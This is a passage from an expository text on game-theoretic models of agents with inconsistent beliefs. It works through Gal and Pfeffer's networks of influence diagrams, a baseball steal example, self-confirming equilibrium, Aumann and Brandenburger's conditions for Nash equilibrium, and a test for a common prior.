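Gal and Pfeffer prove that the conversion never adds a cycle if no agent models itself in a loop. Their proof numbers the nodes of each block so that every arrow within the block leads to a higher number. If a decision has the number *n*, its best-response node also gets *n*, the owner's expected action gets *n* + 1/3, and the other agents' expectations get *n* + 2/3. Arrows within a fragment then lead upward. An arrow between fragments starts from an owner's action, at *n* + 1/3. If it leads to another agent's expectation,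 it goes up to *n* + 2/3. It stays level only if it leads to the same agent's action in another block, which happens when the agent models itself as using a different block. A cycle would therefore have to consist entirely of level arrows, which would require an agent to model itself in a loop.

Gal and Pfeffer call such a cycle a self-loop and forbid it. Suppose Alice in *Fast* expects to act as she would in *Slow*, and Alice in *Slow* expects to act as she would in *Fast*. Each action would then copy the other, so neither block would determine what she does.

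The proof assumes that one numbering works for every block, which fails if the order of moves differs between blocks. Suppose that in Bob's block he moves after seeing Alice's action, while in Alice's block she moves after seeing his. If Bob models Alice as using her block, and Alice models Bob as using his, then Bob's action in his block depends on Alice's action in hers, which depends on Bob's action in his. The conversion then creates a cycle, even though neither agent models itself. In the baseball game the managers move simultaneously in every block, so the problem doesn't arise.

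Shared observations can also cause trouble, because step 1 puts a separate copy of them in each block. If both managers can see the score, Bob's forecast of Alice depends on the copy in her block, which may differ from the score he sees. To avoid this, the modeller has to use a single score node that both blocks share.

### Solving the open disagreement

Of the four best-response nodes in the loop, only Alice's in *Fast* and Bob's in *Slow* affect what the real managers do. These two nodes form one ordinary game in which each manager's payoffs are based on his or her own belief about the runner. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

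| | Bob pitches out | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals | 0, 6 | 4, −2 |
| Alice holds | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, for the same reason as before. Alice's payoffs are those of the game with a fast runner, so Bob has to pitch out with probability 2/3 to keep her indifferent. Bob's payoffs are those of the game with a slow runner, so Alice has to steal with probability 0.2 to keep him indifferent.

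Each manager's rate therefore depends on the other's belief:

| | Bob thinks the runner is slow | Bob thinks he is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alice thinks he is slow | steal 0.2, pitch-out 0.2 | steal 1/3, pitch-out 0.2 |
| Alice thinks he is fast | steal 0.2, pitch-out 2/3 | steal 1/3, pitch-out 2/3 |

If Bob openly thinks the runner is slow, persuading Alice that the runner is fast doesn't make her steal more often. Instead, Bob pitches out more than three times as often, because otherwise she would always steal. This depends on the disagreement being open. In the earlier example, Alice thought Bob was unaware of her view, so believing the runner was fast made her steal for certain.

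Alice expects a payoff of 4/3 from this equilibrium and Bob expects −0.4. Their actual payoffs sum to zero, so they can't both be right. If the runner is fast, Alice gets the 4/3 she expects and Bob loses 4/3 instead of 0.4. If the runner is slow, Bob loses the 0.4 he expects and Alice gets only 0.4.

### What an agent should do and what it is expected to do

In the open disagreement, both managers act on their own reasoning. Gal and Pfeffer's solution also allows for agents who don't, by giving every decision in every block two strategies. The best response strategy is what the agent should do, given its beliefs about how the others will act. The actually played strategy is the agent's predicted behaviour. It combines the best response with the actions from other blocks, using the probabilities in the agent's Mod node for its own decision. Best responses depend on what the other agents will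 actually play, so the modeller has to solve for both strategies together.

Suppose Bob and Alice both know that he will give in to public pressure and pitch out with probability 0.3. If his best response is to pitch out with probability *r*, he actually does so with probability 0.3 + 0.7*r*. With a slow runner, even 0.3 is above Alice's threshold of 0.2, so she holds. Bob should then save the pitch, so *r* = 0, but he still pitches out with probability 0.3. With a fast runner, the actual probability has to be 2/3 to keep Alice indifferent, so Bob can fully offset the pressure by lowering *r* from 2/3 to about 0.52.

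An agent can also foresee that one of its choices will distort the next. In another of Gal and Pfeffer's examples, a toothpaste company decides first whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. The probability of high sales is 0.5 without advertising and 0.7 with it, but the executives know that once they advertise, they will believe it is 0.9. The main block uses the true probabilities, while a *Bias* block fixes the advertising decision at "yes" and uses 0.9. The Mod node for the production decision selects *Bias* if the company advertises and the main block if it doesn't.

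| Decisions | Profit if sales are high | Profit if sales are low | True expected profit | Expected profit in *Bias* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise, increase production | 70 | −130 | 10 | 50 |
| Advertise, keep production steady | 50 | −40 | 23 | 41 |
| Don't advertise, increase production | 80 | −60 | 10 | n/a |
| Don't advertise, keep production steady | 60 | −30 | 15 | n/a |

After advertising, the company should keep production steady, because its expected profit is then 23, compared with 10 if it increases production. But the biased executives expect 50 from increasing production and 41 from keeping it steady, so they increase it. Advertising therefore leads to an expected profit of 10, less than the 15 the company can expect without it. Executives who foresee this don't advertise. If they could trust themselves to stay unbiased, they would advertise and expect 23.

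The loss of 130 in the first row corrects the loss of 70 that Gal and Pfeffer print. With a loss of 70, the true expected profit would be 28, and even unbiased executives would have a reason to increase production. The bias would then do no harm, and the company would advertise, contrary to the paper's solution.

Even with the corrected figure, the formal definitions don't determine the best response after advertising. The Mod node assigns that decision to *Bias* with certainty, so the best-response node in the main block has no effect on profit and any choice there counts as optimal. Adding a small probability that the executives stay unbiased would fix this. The modeller also has to optimise each decision for the payoff in its own block. Gal and Pfeffer define an agent's payoff in a MAID as the sum of all its payoff nodes, which in the combined diagram would make the biased executives give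 weight to profits calculated from probabilities they don't believe.

### Errors in the published baseball solutions

The baseball solutions in Gal and Pfeffer's paper don't follow from its printed tables either. In their original game, the pitching team catches a stealing runner with probability 0.8 after a pitch-out and 0.6 otherwise. When Alice is leading, a successful steal is worth 110 to her. If the other team catches the runner, she loses 60 after a pitch-out and 80 otherwise. Stealing is therefore worth 0.2 × 110 − 0.8 × 60 = −26 against a pitch-out and 0.4 × 110 − 0.6 × 80 = −4 otherwise. Holding is worth more in both cases, at 10 against a pitch-out and 0 otherwise.

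Holding is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so she should never steal and Bob should never pitch out. The paper instead reports a mixed equilibrium in which she steals with probability 0.2 and he pitches out with probability 0.3. When Bob is leading, stealing gives Alice −50 or −16 and holding gives her 20 or 0, yet the paper reports that she steals with probability 0.8.

A misprint might explain part of this. If the catch rate without a pitch-out is 0.5 instead of 0.6, then in the equilibrium with Alice leading, she steals with probability 0.20 and Bob pitches out with probability 0.29, very close to the published figures. But when Bob is leading, the same change gives 0.27 and 0.07, while the paper has 0.8 and 0.5.

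The paper's version of the open disagreement has a similar problem. It uses catch rates of 0.4 and 0.2 for a fast runner and 0.8 and 0.6 for a slow one. With those numbers, if Alice thinks the runner is fast, she does better by stealing, whatever Bob does. If Bob thinks the runner is slow, he should respond with a pitch-out. But in the published solution, she holds and he doesn't pitch out. The printed table for Bob's Mod node also contradicts the text, because it points to his own block instead of Alice's.

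One inconsistency, in an example with two pitches, doesn't involve payoffs. Bob has a 0.3 probability of giving in to pressure on the second pitch, and his best response when Alice is leading is to pitch out with probability 0.2. His overall probability of pitching out in that case should therefore be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, but the paper gives 0.58. These errors don't affect the definitions, but they make the published solutions unsuitable as test cases for software that handles such networks.

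### Networks compared with Bayesian games

A Bayesian game is a type space with actions and payoffs added. Gal and Pfeffer (2004) described an earlier version of their language as strictly more expressive than Bayesian games. By 2008 they considered the two equally expressive, so the argument for using networks is now that they are smaller and easier to read.

Any Bayesian game can be converted into a network whose size is proportional to the game's size. Each type becomes a block. A chance node in the block holds that type's probabilities over the other agents' types, and the node's value determines which of the other agents' blocks the Mod nodes select.

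Gal and Pfeffer describe only a brute-force method for the opposite conversion, from a network to a Bayesian game. It converts the network into a MAID, the MAID into a decision tree, and the tree into a table of complete strategies, which is a Bayesian game with one type per agent. In the worst case, the tree is exponential in the number of things agents observe before deciding, and the table is exponential in the size of the tree. Gal and Pfeffer note that more compact conversions may exist, so an equivalent Bayesian game may not need to be this large.

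A network shortens the description most clearly when there are many agents. With ten agents who have two types each, a fully written-out Bayesian game gives every type a probability for each of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations of the others' types. A network needs only nine probabilities for each type if an agent's beliefs about the others are independent, though the reduction is much smaller if those beliefs are heavily correlated. It doesn't shorten the description for Alice and Bob, whose disagreement takes two rows in a table of types and two blocks of ten nodes in a network.

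Gal and Pfeffer also argue that types are hard to interpret, because a type combines what an agent has observed with how it thinks. A poker player's type includes both her cards and her opinion of how often the others bluff. In a network, the cards are nodes she observes and the opinion belongs to a block.

When a Bayesian game builds uncertain facts into the payoffs, its types can also hide the reasons for a payoff. The payoff table for the open disagreement doesn't show whether Alice values stealing because she thinks the runner is fast or because she particularly wants the base. The network does, because the *Fast* block has its own node for the speed. The type spaces in the previous section showed the source of the disagreement just as clearly, because they listed the speed separately.

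### Do the networks assume a common prior?

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, develop a related kind of diagram for agents with inconsistent beliefs. They write that networks of influence diagrams assume a common prior over types and that their own diagrams do not. Gal and Pfeffer, however, say that networks of influence diagrams relax this assumption.

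A test from Foxabbott and colleagues' own paper supports Gal and Pfeffer. Beliefs are consistent with a common prior only if some distribution *p* over the possible situations satisfies

*p*(*s*′) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) *P*ᵢ(*s*′ | *s*)

for every situation *s*′ and every agent *i*, where *P*ᵢ(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability that agent *i* gives to *s*′ when the true situation is *s*. In other words, an agent's probability for each situation, averaged over all the situations, must equal the prior probability.

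In the open disagreement, the runner may be fast or slow, and the managers' beliefs are the same in both situations. Alice always gives probability 1 to "fast" and Bob always gives probability 1 to "slow", so the condition requires both *p*(fast) = 1 and *p*(slow) = 1, which no distribution satisfies. A network of two blocks can still represent this case, so the networks don't need a common prior.

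A network without a common prior still has a solution, because any finite MAID in which agents remember their earlier observations and choices has at least one Nash equilibrium. In *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, Kojevnikov and Song (2025) prove more generally that equilibria exist under broad conditions in games with finitely many players who hold mutually inconsistent beliefs.

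The conversion to a single MAID may contribute to the confusion, since it puts all the agents' beliefs in one diagram with one probability distribution. But that distribution covers a separate copy of the runner's speed for each block, so it doesn't represent any shared opinion about the actual runner.

Changing the payoffs can also remove a disagreement. Gal and Pfeffer cite the economist Roger Myerson's 1991 result that any finite game with inconsistent beliefs has a counterpart with consistent beliefs and the same expected payoffs. The payoff table for the open disagreement works this way. Two managers who agreed on every number in it would play as Alice and Bob do, but their interests would no longer be directly opposed, and the table would not show how likely either manager thinks the runner is to reach the next base.

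## Representing two agents who disagree about a third

How to model a disagreement about a third party depends on whether the third party makes choices. The baseball runner follows orders, so his speed is a fact that the managers can hold different beliefs about. If the third party does make a choice, the other two can disagree about what she would do, and they may never find out who is right. An agent who faces two others also has to decide whether their choices are linked, because if she gets this wrong she can choose badly even when she is right about each of them separately.

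### When the third party makes no choice

In the open disagreement, both managers knew that they disagreed about the runner, but often only one side suspects a disagreement. In the earlier case, Bob thinks the runner is slow but gives probability 0.8 to Alice thinking it is common knowledge that the runner is fast. We can change one detail so that Bob now thinks that if Alice agrees with him that the runner is slow, she also understands his doubts about her.

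The *Fast* and *Slow* blocks from the open disagreement are enough to represent this. Bob's Mod node for Alice's decision in *Slow* now gives 0.8 to *Fast* and 0.2 to *Slow*, and every other Mod node points to its own block. Nothing in *Fast* refers to *Slow*, so the modeller can solve *Fast* first. Alice steals there with probability 1/3, as before.

Bob therefore expects a steal with probability at least 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.267. This is above his threshold of 0.2, so he always pitches out, whereas he would do so a fifth of the time if the slow speed were common knowledge.

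To find where his behaviour switches, let *w* be the probability he gives to Alice using *Fast*, and let *s* be the probability that the Alice in *Slow* steals. Bob expects a steal with probability *w*/3 + (1 − *w*)*s*. If *w* is above 0.6, the first term alone exceeds 0.2. Bob pitches out, the Alice in *Slow* foresees this, and she holds. If *w* is below 0.6, neither manager in *Slow* can settle on one action, for the same reason as in the original game. The Alice in *Slow* then has to keep Bob indifferent, which requires

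*s* = (0.2 − *w*/3) / (1 − *w*).

She steals less often as *w* rises, to make up for the other Alice's stealing more, and at 0.6 she can't go any lower.

| Bob's probability that Alice uses *Fast* | Steal probability of the Alice in *Slow* | Steal probability Bob expects | Probability that Bob pitches out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |

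The switching point depends on what the agreeing Alice knows about Bob. In the earlier version, she steals with probability 0.2 whatever Bob suspects, so any positive *w* pushes Bob's forecast above his threshold. Moving from that version to this one raises the switching point from 0 to 0.6, even though Bob's first- and second-order beliefs stay the same.

A mistaken suspicion hurts Bob. If Alice really agrees with him and knows what he suspects, she holds, he wastes a pitch, and she gets 2, whereas she would have expected only 0.4 if their agreement had been common knowledge.

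Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob doesn't pitch out in this example, but this is another solution that doesn't follow from their printed payoffs. With those payoffs, when Alice is leading, Bob expects 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 if he pitches out and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 if he doesn't.

### When the third party chooses

Ann, Bob and Carol play a game. Ann decides whether to continue or stop. If she continues, Bob faces the same decision. If either stops, Carol chooses left or right without seeing who stopped.

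| Outcome | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| Someone stops and Carol chooses left | 3 | 0 |
| Someone stops and Carol chooses right | 0 | 3 |

Suppose Ann expects Carol to choose right and Bob expects her to choose left. Each expects to get 0 by stopping, so both continue and get 1 each. Carol never moves, so neither forecast is tested, however often they play.

This outcome can't occur if Ann and Bob share the same forecast of Carol. If they both expect her to choose left with probability *p*, Ann will continue only if 3*p* is at most 1, and Bob only if 3(1 − *p*) is at most 1. These two quantities add up to 3, so they can't both be at most 1. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob both respond to the same strategy for Carol, so no Nash equilibrium produces this outcome.

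The modeller therefore has to give each player a separate forecast of Carol. In a network, this takes two blocks, one where Carol is an automaton who chooses left and one where she is an automaton who chooses right. In the main block, Ann's Mod node for Carol's decision points to the block where Carol chooses right, and Bob's points to the block where she chooses left. Converting the network to a single diagram already makes separate copies of whatever depends on Carol's choice, so the two forecasts don't conflict.

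*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) introduced a solution concept that allows such outcomes. Each player's strategy must be a best response to her beliefs about the others' play, and those beliefs must be correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about what would happen if someone deviated can be wrong, and different players' beliefs "may be wrong in different ways" (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993). *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2022) describes the concept as characterising the points where learning stops when players may get only imperfect feedback about each round.

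Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. The converse holds in games with simultaneous moves if the players see everyone's action after each round, because no part of the game then goes unobserved. Reading-group slides on Fudenberg and Levine's paper, *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, list three ways the concepts can otherwise differ: two players may disagree about a third, a player may believe that her opponents' choices are correlated, or different beliefs may justify different strategies for the same player.

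The Ann and Bob example depends on Carol not seeing who stopped. If she could, she might choose right after Ann stops and left after Bob stops. Both forecasts would then be correct, since they would concern two separate decisions, and continuing would be a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine claimed more generally that a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium if beliefs meet certain conditions, including one they called consistency. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved this with a counterexample; the result needs a stronger form of consistency.

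### Which disagreements survive learning

So far, Ann and Bob have ignored Carol's reasons for choosing. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) study what happens when players know one another's payoffs and use them to predict unobserved choices. Their example, a version of a game by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps, has the same structure as Ann and Bob's.

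If Carol prefers right no matter who has stopped, Ann and Bob can both work out that she would choose right. Bob then stops and gets 3. If she always prefers left, Ann stops. In either case, Ann and Bob no longer disagree once they know Carol's payoffs.

It can survive if Carol's preference depends on who stopped. Suppose she wants to punish that person, by choosing right if it was Ann and left if it was Bob. She can't see who it was, so she has to guess. Ann may think Carol would blame her, and Bob may think Carol would blame him, so both continue for fear of blame. They agree about Carol's payoffs and her rationality, but disagree about what she would believe if one of them unexpectedly stopped.

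To represent this, Dekel and colleagues give each player a set of possible versions, each consisting of a strategy and a belief that supports it. Carol needs one version who suspects Ann and chooses right, and another who suspects Bob and chooses left. Ann's forecast uses the first and Bob's uses the second. Each forecast must be one that some version of Carol could justify. The 1999 paper also suggests an experiment to test the prediction that subjects who know the others' payoffs should settle on fewer outcomes than subjects who don't.

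Players' knowledge of one another's observations can rule out further disagreements. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) gives an example in which one player can join a venture or stay out and get 0. Two others play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and one of them wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A player who joins the venture gets the second player's winnings or losses plus 0.1.

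If the other two play only when she joins, she may stay out because she expects the second player to lose, and she never learns otherwise. If they play in every round and see each other's choices, that expectation is no longer reasonable, even though she still sees nothing when she stays out. She can infer that experienced players show heads and tails equally often, so her expected payoff from joining is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.1. Likewise, if Ann knew that Bob had often watched Carol make this choice, she would have to take his forecast more seriously.

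Players can also test their beliefs. Suppose Ann plays each round with a new Bob and a new Carol, all Carols behave alike, and Ann is 90% sure that the Carols choose right. Stopping once has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so she expects to lose 0.7 in the round when she tests. If the Carols choose left, she gains 2 in every later round. Her expected gain is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per later round, so the test is worthwhile if at least four rounds remain. Ann won't test if she is impatient or is certain that the Carols choose right. Fudenberg and Kamada note that very patient players experiment enough to rule out outcomes that are not Nash.

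That result assumes large populations in which today's choice doesn't affect how future opponents behave. If the same three people played every round, Bob would also learn from Ann's test. If Carol chose right, he would learn that stopping gives him 3 and would stop from then on, leaving Ann with nothing. Ann would therefore expect to lose by testing, no matter how many rounds remained. In a large population, people in the same role may also hold different beliefs, with one Ann fearing Carol's choice and another not. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium with heterogeneous beliefs* (2018) extends Fudenberg and Kamada's solution concept to such cases.

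Disagreements about facts are usually less stable. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine showed in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (2004) that if players see both the actions and the facts after each round, the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria with a common prior. Baseball managers don't observe a runner's speed directly, but they can learn about it from repeated steal attempts, because the pitching team catches slow runners more often. Managers who began with some doubt would eventually agree, but Ann and Bob get no such evidence about Carol.

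Finally, a player may be unaware of something the third party can do. *Self-Confirming Games* (Schipper, 2017) gives an example in which one player delegates a task because she doesn't know about one of the other player's actions. When the other player takes that action, she learns of it and faces a different game from then on. Two agents can therefore keep disagreeing about what Carol is able to do only if nobody's play reveals the missing option.

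### When forecasts form an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players must know about one another for their conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. They interpreted a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do, so if two players disagree about a third, it is unclear what the third player's mixed strategy is.

In a two-player game, conjectures about a player can't disagree, because only the other player has one. By Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A, if both players know the payoff functions, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Nothing has to be common knowledge, and the players don't need a common prior.

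Colin knows that Rowena is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him. He therefore considers possible only those actions of hers that are best responses to that conjecture. The same holds for the actions of Colin's that Rowena considers possible. So each conjecture contains only best responses to the other, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires.

Theorem A covers the open disagreement about the runner if each manager's payoff function gives the payoffs that manager expects. The managers know these functions and each other's conjectures, and their conjectures form an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover the one-sided case, in which Bob is unsure which Alice he faces and so doesn't know her conjecture.

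Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how one person can know what another expects, which may seem a strong requirement. A car buyer knows which statistics about customers' bargaining the salesman has seen, so she knows what he expects of her. He may not realise that she knows this, but Theorem A doesn't require him to.

With three or more players, a conjecture covers combinations of actions, so Rowena's gives a probability to each pair of actions by Colin and a third player, Matt. This creates two problems, which Bach and Cabessa (2023) name in *Lexicographic agreeing to disagree and perfect equilibrium*. The projection problem is that all of a player's opponents must hold the same belief about him, and the independence problem is that each player must treat the others' choices as independent.

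Theorem B solves both problems with stronger assumptions. The players must have a common prior, know the payoff functions and that the others are rational, and have common knowledge of their conjectures. Then everyone has the same conjecture about each player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses the common prior to connect the conjectures:

1. Restrict the prior to the situations in which the conjectures are common knowledge, and let *Q* be the resulting distribution over everyone's actions.
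2. Each player knows his own action, and his conjecture is the same in all these situations, whichever action he takes. Under *Q*, his action is therefore independent of the others' actions taken together.
3. It follows that his conjecture is just what *Q* implies about the others' actions. This is true of every player, so any two of them agree about a third.
4. Since step 2 applies to each player in turn, all the actions are independent of one another. The argument for Theorem A then shows that each action is a best response.

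Ann can infer from Bob's willingness to continue that he gives left a probability of at least 2/3, and he can infer that she gives it at most 1/3. The theorem implies that if these bounds are common knowledge, Ann's and Bob's beliefs can't come from a common prior. With a common prior, her probabilities and his would have the same average over the situations in which the bounds are common knowledge, but her average is at most 1/3 and his is at least 2/3.

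### Why agreement about the third player is not enough

Aumann and Brandenburger stress that Theorem B needs its extra assumptions for more than making players agree about a third. Even if a modeller assumes that agreement outright, the conditions of Theorem A don't guarantee an equilibrium among three players.

In the game that shows this, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and their payoffs don't depend on what Matt does. Matt can bet that the pennies match, which pays 3 if they do and 0 if they don't, or take a certain 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads with probability ½. The bet then pays 1.5 on average, so Matt takes the 2.

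Suppose instead that Matt thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails, but will match with probability ¾. The bet is now worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. Rowena and Colin each consider the other equally likely to choose heads or tails, and both expect Matt to bet. The players have no common prior, but their conjectures and their rationality can all be common knowledge, and any two players agree about the third. The conjectures are still not an equilibrium, because if Rowena and Colin choose independently, each with equal chances of heads and tails, Matt should take the certain 2.

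Another version of the game has one, but the players know less about one another. The possible situations are grouped into three boxes. Rowena and Colin always know which box they are in, and Matt sees only a signal. The table gives the probability of each combination and the signal Matt receives.

| | Pennies match | Pennies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 18/52, signal 1 | 18/52, signal 0 |
| Box 2 | 6/52, signal 2 | 6/52, signal 1 |
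| Box 3 | 2/52, signal 3 | 2/52, signal 2 |

Within each box, the pennies match half the time, so Rowena and Colin are rational to treat each other as random. Matt thinks the pennies match with probability ¾ after either signal 1 (18/24) or signal 2 (6/8). In box 2 he must have received one of these two signals, so Rowena and Colin know his conjecture without knowing his signal. Matt also knows what they expect of each other, because this is the same in every box where his signal is possible. Only what they expect of him differs between those boxes.

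That last qualification would matter if Matt received signal 1, since box 1 also contains a Matt who takes the certain 2. The example therefore uses a situation in box 2 in which Matt has received signal 2. He considers boxes 2 and 3 possible and bets in both, so Rowena and Colin expect a bet in either. Each player knows the others' conjectures, and the players agree about what each individual will do, yet the result is again not an equilibrium. The conjectures aren't common knowledge, because Matt thinks the players may be in box 3, where Rowena and Colin couldn't tell signal 2 from signal 3 and so wouldn't know his conjecture. Adding more boxes extends the shared knowledge to any finite order, but the result is still not an equilibrium.

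Common knowledge of the separate forecasts doesn't help either. In another of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, everyone thinks each player is equally likely to take either of two actions, this is common knowledge, and there is a common prior. But when Rowena chooses "up", she also believes that Colin's and Matt's actions are coordinated so that "up" gives her a payoff of 1 for certain. If they chose independently, she would expect only 0.5 from "up" and more from "down". The missing condition is common knowledge of her whole conjecture about the pair.

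If a modeller assumes both agreement and independence, mutual knowledge of the game, of rationality and of the conjectures is enough for Nash equilibrium, without a common prior. Aumann and Brandenburger mention this result but consider independence dubious when probabilities represent personal beliefs. One player may well think that two others have read the same book on strategy, even if they never communicate.

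### Weaker conditions

Paulo Barelli relaxed Theorem B in 2009 by replacing the common prior with a condition that requires the players' beliefs to be consistent only about actions. Christian Bach and Elias Tsakas went further in 2014 by imposing conditions only on certain pairs of players. The pairs must form a network that stays connected if any one player is removed. This fits disagreement about a third party, because the people who forecast Carol must be linked to one another by a chain that doesn't run through her.

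These results still assume that people know their own beliefs. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* questions this assumption, since most people couldn't say exactly what odds they would accept in a bet on an election. The paper gives conditions for Nash equilibrium that improve on Bach and Tsakas's by allowing some failures of self-knowledge, but also shows why the assumption can't simply be dropped.

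In one of its examples, there are three equally likely states. A player called *b* recognises the middle state, but in either outer state he thinks he is equally likely to be in that state or the middle one. His opponent chooses *d* in the middle state and *u* in the others. Against *d*, *b* gets 3 from *l* and 0 from *r*. Against *u*, he gets 0 from *l* and 2 from *r*. In the outer states he expects 1.5 from *l* and 1 from *r*, and in the middle state he expects 3 and 0, so *l* always looks better. But his opponent chooses *u* two-thirds of the time, so *l* averages 1 over the three states, while *r* would average 4/3. He gives too much weight to the middle state because he considers it possible in all three. This can't happen in ordinary models, which assume he would infer from his own uncertainty that he was in an outer state.

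Bach and Cabessa add a different qualification, using a model in which a player has a primary belief and a series of fallback beliefs about possibilities the player considers infinitely less likely. With a common prior and common knowledge of all these beliefs, players must agree on their primary beliefs but can still disagree on the fallback ones. For example, two merchants may agree about when a ship will arrive in ordinary weather but not about what would happen after a pirate attack. A further condition on how the levels of the prior relate to private information restores agreement at every level. Disagreements like Ann and Bob's, about what would follow an event that neither expects, are therefore harder to rule out than disagreements about what they expect to see.

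### When beliefs about two others are linked

Matt's bet depended on how he thought Rowena's and Colin's choices were related. Gal and Pfeffer give a more everyday example, in which Alice, Bob and Carol vote to choose which of them will chair a committee. Alice is the incumbent and keeps the post in a tie. Her payoff is 2 if she is chosen, 1 if she loses but voted for the winner, and 0 otherwise. Bob and Carol would each like to win, and both dislike Alice, so they have a reason to collude.

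Alice gives probability 0.2 to no collusion, 0.3 to a deal to elect Bob, and 0.5 to a deal to elect Carol. These figures are from Gal and Pfeffer's table; their text gives 0.4 for the last one, but then the probabilities would add up to only 0.9. Under either deal, whoever promised to vote for the other breaks the promise with probability 0.1. Suppose that without a deal, Bob and Carol each vote for themselves.

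To represent this, the modeller adds a chance node for collusion and makes Alice's Mod nodes for both votes depend on it. Her beliefs about the pair of votes follow:

- Both vote for Bob with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
- Both vote for Carol with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- Each votes for himself or herself with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Voting for herself is worth 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 to Alice, because she wins only when Bob and Carol split. Voting for Carol is worth 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73, because Carol then wins unless both others vote for Bob. Voting for Bob is worth 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55, so Alice should vote for Carol.

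Now suppose Alice keeps the same forecast for each person but treats the votes as independent. Bob votes for himself with probability 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55, and Carol votes for herself with probability 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73. Multiplying gives different probabilities for the pairs:

| Bob's vote | Carol's vote | Linked | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Bob | 0.27 | 0.55 × 0.27 = 0.149 |
| Carol | Carol | 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.73 = 0.329 |
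| Bob | Carol | 0.28 | 0.55 × 0.73 = 0.402 |
| Carol | Bob | 0 | 0.45 × 0.27 = 0.122 |

The last row describes an absurd case in which each votes for the other. It also produces a tie, so the chance that Alice keeps the post rises from 0.28 to about 0.52.

| Alice votes for | Expected payoff if linked | Expected payoff if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0.73 | 1 − 0.149 = 0.85 |
| Herself | 0.56 | 2 × 0.523 = 1.05 |
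| Bob | 0.55 | 1 − 0.329 = 0.67 |

Treating the votes as independent reverses her decision. Judged by the linked probabilities, voting for herself costs her 0.17.

The assumption that Bob and Carol vote for themselves when they have no deal fits the rest of the solution. If Alice votes for Carol, Carol wins by voting for herself, however Bob votes. Gal and Pfeffer report that Carol instead votes for Bob half the time, but then Bob would win whenever he voted for himself.

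Alice may also be unsure whether the votes are linked. If she gives probability *v* to the linked model and the rest to the independent one, voting for Carol is worth about 0.85 − 0.12*v* and voting for herself is worth about 1.05 − 0.49*v*. Voting for Carol is better when *v* is above roughly 0.53. Two advisers who agree exactly on how likely Bob and Carol are to vote for each candidate can therefore give Alice opposite advice because they disagree about whether the votes are linked. Asking them about one voter at a time would not reveal this disagreement.

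## Testing whether different information explains the disagreement

If Alice gives the runner a 0.8 chance of being fast and Bob gives him 0.3, they may have started with the same opinion and then seen different things, or they may disagree in a way that no difference in information could explain. A modeller can't tell which from these two numbers alone, but can check after writing down a whole type space.

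### Checking a finite type space

Call a combination of a fact and one type for each agent a situation. A finite type space has a common prior if some probability distribution *p* over the situations gives every type a positive probability and satisfies

*P*ₜ(*s*) = *p*(*s*) / *p*(*t*)

for every type *t* and every situation *s* that includes it. Here *P*ₜ(*s*) is the probability that type *t* gives to *s*, and *p*(*t*) is the total prior probability of the situations that include *t*.

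This condition fixes ratios. If a type considers one situation twice as likely as another, the prior must do so too. The modeller can therefore start anywhere and work outward:

1. Look for a situation that includes two types that disagree about whether it is possible, one giving it a positive probability and the other zero. If there is one, there is no common prior.
2. Give any remaining situation an arbitrary weight.
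3. Use each type's ratios to find the weights of the other situations that include that type, and continue from those.
4. If two routes give the same situation different weights, there is no common prior. Otherwise, divide all the weights by their total to get one.

If some situations can't be reached from the first, the modeller repeats the last three steps for them.

Two cases that differ in a single number show how this works. In both, Alice has timed the runner and knows his speed. Bob has only a vague impression, so his probability that the runner is fast is either 0.4 or 0.5, and Alice doesn't know which. If the runner is slow, she considers Bob's two estimates equally likely in both cases. If the runner is fast, she assigns probability 0.4 to Bob's lower estimate and 0.6 to his higher one in the first case, but considers them equally likely in the second. All of this is common knowledge.

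| Speed | Bob's probability of "fast" | Weight in the first case | Weight in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| fast | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| slow | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| slow | 0.4 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

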